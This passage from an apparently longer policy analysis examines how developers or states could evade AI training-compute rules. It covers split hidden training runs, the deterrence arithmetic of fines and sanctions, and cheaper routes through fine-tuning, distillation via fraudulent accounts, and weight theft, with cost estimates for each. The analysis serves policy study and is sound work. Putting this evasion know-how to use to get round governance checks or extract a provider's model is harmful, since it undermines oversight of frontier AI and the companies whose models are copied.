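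The punishment is also different, because a government can't be fined in the ordinary way. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions as a way to bring reluctant countries into the agreement, and these could also serve as a punishment. Suppose sanctions would cost the evading state $20 billion, the chance of discovery is 30 percent, and discovery would mean losing the model. The hidden run would then pay if the model were worth more than $10 billion to the state, since 70 percent of that covers $1 billion of hardware and $6 billion of expected sanctions. The United States spends roughly a hundred times as much on its military every year, and a government that expected a lasting military advantage from the model would easily value it at more than $10 billion.

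In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A developer facing a national ban like this could also try to move its work abroad, so *W* would include the value of doing the same work in another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is why their treaty would have to cover nearly every country.

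### Disagreement about how often developers will hide

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in late 2024 that splitting up training could make compute thresholds useless. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he considers rules that would make data centers check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a large model. He argues that anyone could learn from such a rule exactly how to avoid it, by dividing the run so that no single data center provides enough compute to require a check. Three or four pieces might be enough. He also expects attempts to control AI to end up "driving much of AI development into the dark", much as drug laws did with drugs.

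Transformer reported the opposite view from Heim and Pilz. Only a few companies can afford to build many small data centers, and governments can track their chip purchases. If cloud companies shared usage information, a customer who split a training run among them would still stand out. Transformer added that separate sites would need huge amounts of new fiber-optic cable, and that laying it would be easy to see.

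The argument about cable is weaker now because Rahman's 10^25 run needs only ordinary broadband. Ball did not know whether developers could train across different types of chips or across sites with different owners, but developers have since done both, in Decoupled DiLoCo and Covenant-72B, though far below frontier scale.

The argument about cost has held up much better. Rahman considers large hidden runs technically possible but calls their extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present, and adds that private purchases on this scale are easy to detect in a market economy. Ball does not expect OpenAI or other leading companies to hide their training either, but he worries that some other actor might.

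Much of the disagreement comes from conflating thresholds for a single data center with thresholds for a whole training run. Ball is right that developers can evade identity checks that look at one data center at a time. Splitting a run among a few ordinary data centers wastes little compute and requires neither tiny sites nor smuggled chips. Heim and Pilz are right that the total compute for a frontier run remains expensive and controlled by few organizations, however the developer splits the run. A small company could therefore evade an identity check today, but it could not afford to secretly train a model that rivals frontier models.

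Both sides may have to revise their views if reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training. Transformer notes that governments could then have fewer large facilities to watch, because this stage is easier to spread across sites. Erdil told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well.

### Stricter rules and the reward for cheating

Rahman expects that developers who "encounter regulatory bottlenecks" may become willing to pay for evasion. Replacing a reporting rule with a ban can have this effect, because developers who comply lose the model, which lowers *W* and makes cheating more rewarding. Raising the fine for a false report can only deter, because it increases *F* without changing the developer's gain.

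In the inspection model from the earlier section, a 1 percent chance of detection deters an evader who would gain $4 million and lose $400 million if caught. If a ban raises the gain to $1 billion and the loss stays the same, the chance has to be 71 percent. To deter the evader with a 20 percent chance of detection, the verifier would have to raise the loss to $4 billion, which many companies could not pay. Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt the company, only prison for managers or confiscation of the model would increase the deterrent.

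A hidden model is worth most when everyone else has stopped, so each additional country or company that complies raises the reward for cheating. Lowering the threshold has a similar effect because it makes the best lawful model weaker. It also means that the smallest training run that breaks the rule needs far less compute.

Strict rules also make evasion harder. Scher and colleagues combine their training ban with chip tracking and restrictions on research, and the ban would be much weaker without them. A government that copied only the low threshold would create most of the reward for cheating without making it much harder.

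If a ban punished a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP as severely as one of 10^27 FLOP, an evader that had already exceeded the limit would have no legal reason to keep the run small. Penalties that rise with the amount of compute would provide that reason and reserve the heaviest sanctions for the few runs large enough to produce something new.

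## Stolen weights, distillation and fine-tuning as cheaper routes

The costs described so far apply to an evader who trains a model from scratch. Many evaders would have no reason to do that, because someone else has already trained a model with the abilities they want. An evader can steal a private model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, or download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and fine-tune it for its own purposes.

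### How good the free models are

Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish the weights of models that trail the best closed American ones by a few months. Researchers measure the lag in different ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to match scores closed models had reached. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks each kind can complete, while Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, run their own tests.

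| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Time for Kimi K3.1 Pro to match an earlier frontier score | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
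| CAISI, April 2026 | Several benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The longer figure is probably a better guide for an evader with an unusual task. The date of the estimate also matters, because SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which a frontier company jumps ahead and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test, so open models are further behind the models that companies keep to themselves.

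Several of the best open models also used less compute than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while GPT-5 used 11 times as much and Grok 4 used 86 times as much. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4, and the scores' margins of error overlap. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain such large differences in compute.

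A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP makes little sense for an evader who only wants a good general model. Rahman's 34 sites would cost $31 million and give the model about as much quality-adjusted compute (6.4 × 10^24 FLOP) as Kimi K2.5, which is free. The $3.8 billion run would reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but open models are catching up with that too. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* quotes Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. By that figure, K3 would match a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the older methods even if it used no more compute than K2.5. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it probably used considerably more.

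### The cost of fine-tuning

Nobody publishes a standard price for fine-tuning, but it is possible to estimate the compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model. Training on that many tokens with a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, as R1 does, takes

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 9 × 10^20 FLOP

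An H100 running at 40 percent of its full 8-bit speed would need about 310 hours. That would cost about $2,200 even at $7.19 an hour, November's rental price for the much faster B300. Twenty failed attempts would add less than $50,000. Staff and good training data would probably cost more than the chips.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Adjusting every parameter of Kimi K3 would take about 34 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter, which is the memory of about 420 H100s. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model need much less, but just storing K3 with 4 bits per parameter takes 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than 16 H100s hold. A memory limit like MIRI's would therefore restrict the use of the largest open models as well as training, though smaller models would fit easily within it.

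The fine-tuning also leaves very little to discover, because it involves no network of sites, unusual power bill or large purchase, and downloading an open model is lawful. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would make approval compulsory at 10^22 FLOP, 11 times the amount in this example.

Fine-tuning works best for an evader with a narrow aim, because it can make a model much better at a particular task but can't supply the broad knowledge that comes from pre-training. Some dangerous abilities need no further training. In an October 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

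### The accusations of distillation

An evader who wants a better model than the open ones can try to distill a closed model by training their own model on its outputs. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions, and the practice is controversial only when a competitor does it without permission.

In February 2026, two American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters reported that OpenAI had told a US House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to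 DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from account and network data, and that industry partners had confirmed some of the identifications. Just Security considers OpenAI's disclosure to Congress consistent with Anthropic's claims. Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic used the case to argue for export controls. Their records are good evidence of who requested the answers, but can't show how much the answers improved the resulting models.

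The White House made a further accusation in July, when science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) from ChinaTechNews.com. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), from The News International, reports that China insisted its AI sector had progressed independently.

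*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes one Moonshot employee who replied with a joke that the company must have trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between the releases of Fable and K3. The short gap is a good argument against the idea that the whole model was based on Fable's outputs, but a weaker one against the charge that Moonshot used them in the last stages of training, which can be short. Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days. The employee gave 1 July as Fable's release date, which is when Anthropic restored its two most advanced models after withdrawing them in June. If Fable was one of them, customers could have used it earlier.

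### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It calls the evidence patchy. The savings look enormous on some mathematics tests but much smaller across a broad range of tasks. Smaller student models also fall further short of the teacher. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 percent. An evader with very small sites would be limited to students too small to acquire all of the teacher's abilities.

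Two witnesses disagreed about the importance of distillation at a congressional hearing in April 2026. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute think tank, argued in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that copying is the natural explanation. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, replied in effect that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers have made real innovations.

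The steady lag is weak evidence for Mahmood's view, because a steady gap in compute would also produce it, and Epoch AI favors that explanation. Interconnects judges that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of K3's performance.

K3 does worse in at least one area, exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this weakness fits the distillation allegations, because a student model learns only what its teacher's answers contain. But CAISI based its estimate of K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and K3 could also be weak in this area because its developer had not worked on it.

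Distillation costs little. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, these would cost $2.5 million, and training a model of R1's size on them would cost about $55,000 by the method used above. Advanced chips matter mainly for building the student model beforehand and for the reinforcement learning that usually follows, although Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires them. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take 16 H100s less than three weeks.

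Distillation can also make a hidden run much cheaper. If it cut the compute an evader needs by a factor of four, a target of 10^26 FLOP would become 2.5 × 10^25. Interpolating between Rahman's results, the hardware cost would fall from $3.8 billion to about $150 million. For a target of 10^25 FLOP, it would fall from $31 million to about $5 million. Costs fall by more than a factor of four because small sites become much less efficient as their number grows. The factor of four is a guess within Epoch AI's range, but savings of this size suggest that an evader would combine these methods.

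Distillation is more likely to be exposed than fine-tuning, because the company that owns the teacher model sees every request. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But the provider can usually do little beyond closing accounts and telling others. Distillation breaches its terms of service, but experts quoted by Shen point out that copyright does not protect a model's output. Detecting distillation also does not show how much compute the evader used.

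### Theft of a finished model

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities without paying to train it, as Mahmood told the committee. For a model at the 2026 frontier, the thief avoids spending about $1 billion on hardware in a single hidden facility, or $27 billion in small sites. The weights may take up only a few terabytes.

Protecting that file from a determined government is very difficult. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a five-level security scale by researchers at RAND, a research organization. The first level protects against amateur hackers and untargeted attacks. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable state agencies, which can spend years on an operation and employ more than 1,000 people for such work. Sella Nevo, the scale's lead author, said that a project would need the fifth level only if such a rival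 made it a top priority. He also said there was no reliable way to put an AI system on the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights.

There is little public evidence of actual theft. Mahmood, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, told the committee that insiders believe governments regularly steal frontier weights, but the insiders are anonymous and outsiders can't check their belief. In the best documented case, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology, including its data centers. Documents like these can help someone build a training cluster, but whoever gets them still has to pay for the chips and the training.

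Most of the risk in stealing weights comes during the theft itself. An intruder or a recruited employee may get caught, and the penalties for espionage are far heavier than a fine under California's SB 53. Afterward, the thief needs only enough chips to run the model, and those can fit in an ordinary server room. A stolen model, like any hidden model, would suit a state better than a company that needs customers.

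### Prices compared with a hidden run

The table uses the estimates above and Rahman's hardware costs. It excludes staff costs, and the figures for distillation and fine-tuning assume the evader already has a suitable open model.

| Route | FLOP the evader performs | Rough cost | What it gets | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens | 9 × 10^20 | $2,200 | An open model, improved at a chosen task | Almost none |
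| Distillation with 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | $2.6 million | Part of a closed model's ability | High, but with light penalties |
| Theft | None for training | Unknown | All of a closed model's ability | High during the theft, low afterward |
| Hidden run, 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | $31 million | About the level of an open model from January 2026 | 34 sites |
| Hidden run, 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $3.8 billion | About 3.6 times Kimi K2.5's training compute | 4,706 sites |

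With gigabit connections, the last run might cost only $240 million, still about 90 times the price of the distillation. A private evader would try the methods in the first two rows before those in the last two. A state with a good intelligence service would also consider theft, since it already pays the people who would do it.

### The frontier as a limit

These routes can help an evader catch up, such as a company without access to frontier models or a government that wants its own copy. They cannot produce an ability that nobody has yet built, so by themselves they cannot give an evader a military or commercial lead over everyone else. Epoch AI makes the same distinction, but adds that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. For example, a state could steal a rival's frontier model and train it further on its own chips.

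Catching up also takes time. A copy that arrives four months late is cheap and still very capable, but its owner is always four months behind in a fast-moving market or an arms race. As with a long hidden training run, the delay makes the model less valuable to the evader, and worthless to some evaders.

If a worldwide ban stopped frontier training, existing open models would remain on computers everywhere, and nobody could recall them, but there would be no newer models to steal or distill. Once an evader had copied the best model made before the ban, it could improve the copy only through fine-tuning, better software or hidden training. The case for a secret frontier run is therefore strongest under a ban and weakest under reporting rules, where the evader can keep copying newer models. If one country did train a better model in secret, its rivals might find it cheaper to steal that model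 than to train their own.

### Evidence that chips still matter

Chinese companies appear to want restricted chips badly, which suggests that copying can't replace training entirely. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, describes Moonshot's plans for a model significantly larger than K3 and its search for more of Nvidia's newest chips to train it.

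The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expects to take at least twice as long between releases if it loses access to chips abroad, a possibility raised by the US rule of 19 November on foreign data centers. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it is too early to check the forecast. A company that hopes for looser controls might also want to describe them as harmful.

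If the forecast is right, Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months, as long as each new release still came as close to the frontier as before. This is because a model replaced every six months is three months old on average, while one replaced every year is six months old. The lag would grow more if a chip shortage also made each release weaker.

The same article reports that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. This suggests that distillation matters more to Z.ai than Interconnects' judgment of K3 would imply, though one such source is weak evidence. Better design can make up for some missing chips. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion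 parameters and, according to the company, matches models three or four times larger.

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. It concluded that copying and cleverness narrow a tenfold disadvantage but probably don't eliminate it. This is consistent with Chinese companies still being several months behind despite distillation, smuggled chips, rented chips and talented researchers.

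### Rules based only on training compute

A training threshold applies to whoever performs the operations. It works reasonably well for the company that first builds a new ability, because that still takes an enormous amount of compute, but badly for everyone who obtains the ability afterward. The fine-tuning in the earlier example uses about 1/11,000 of the European threshold, and theft uses no training compute.

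Counting more kinds of compute would not solve this. The EU already counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so even if a teacher model used a trillion parameters per token, generating 100 billion tokens would add only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A law could instead count the compute used to train the teacher, but that would also cover many small developers who lawfully train on AI-generated text.

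Rules based on capability handle copies better than rules based on training compute. The European Commission can place a model under the stricter rules whatever its training compute, so it could cover a distilled or fine-tuned model if someone had tested it. A model that its owner keeps secret would escape these rules too.

Compute rules can still delay the spread of a dangerous ability. If open models remain four to eight months behind, a regulator alerted by a frontier company's first report of the ability has about that long to prepare before anyone can download a similar model. Theft of the weights could shorten that warning. A government that relies on a training threshold therefore also has to protect the models above it from theft. This is especially true under a ban, because the best existing weights would then be worth more to an evader than any chips it could hide.
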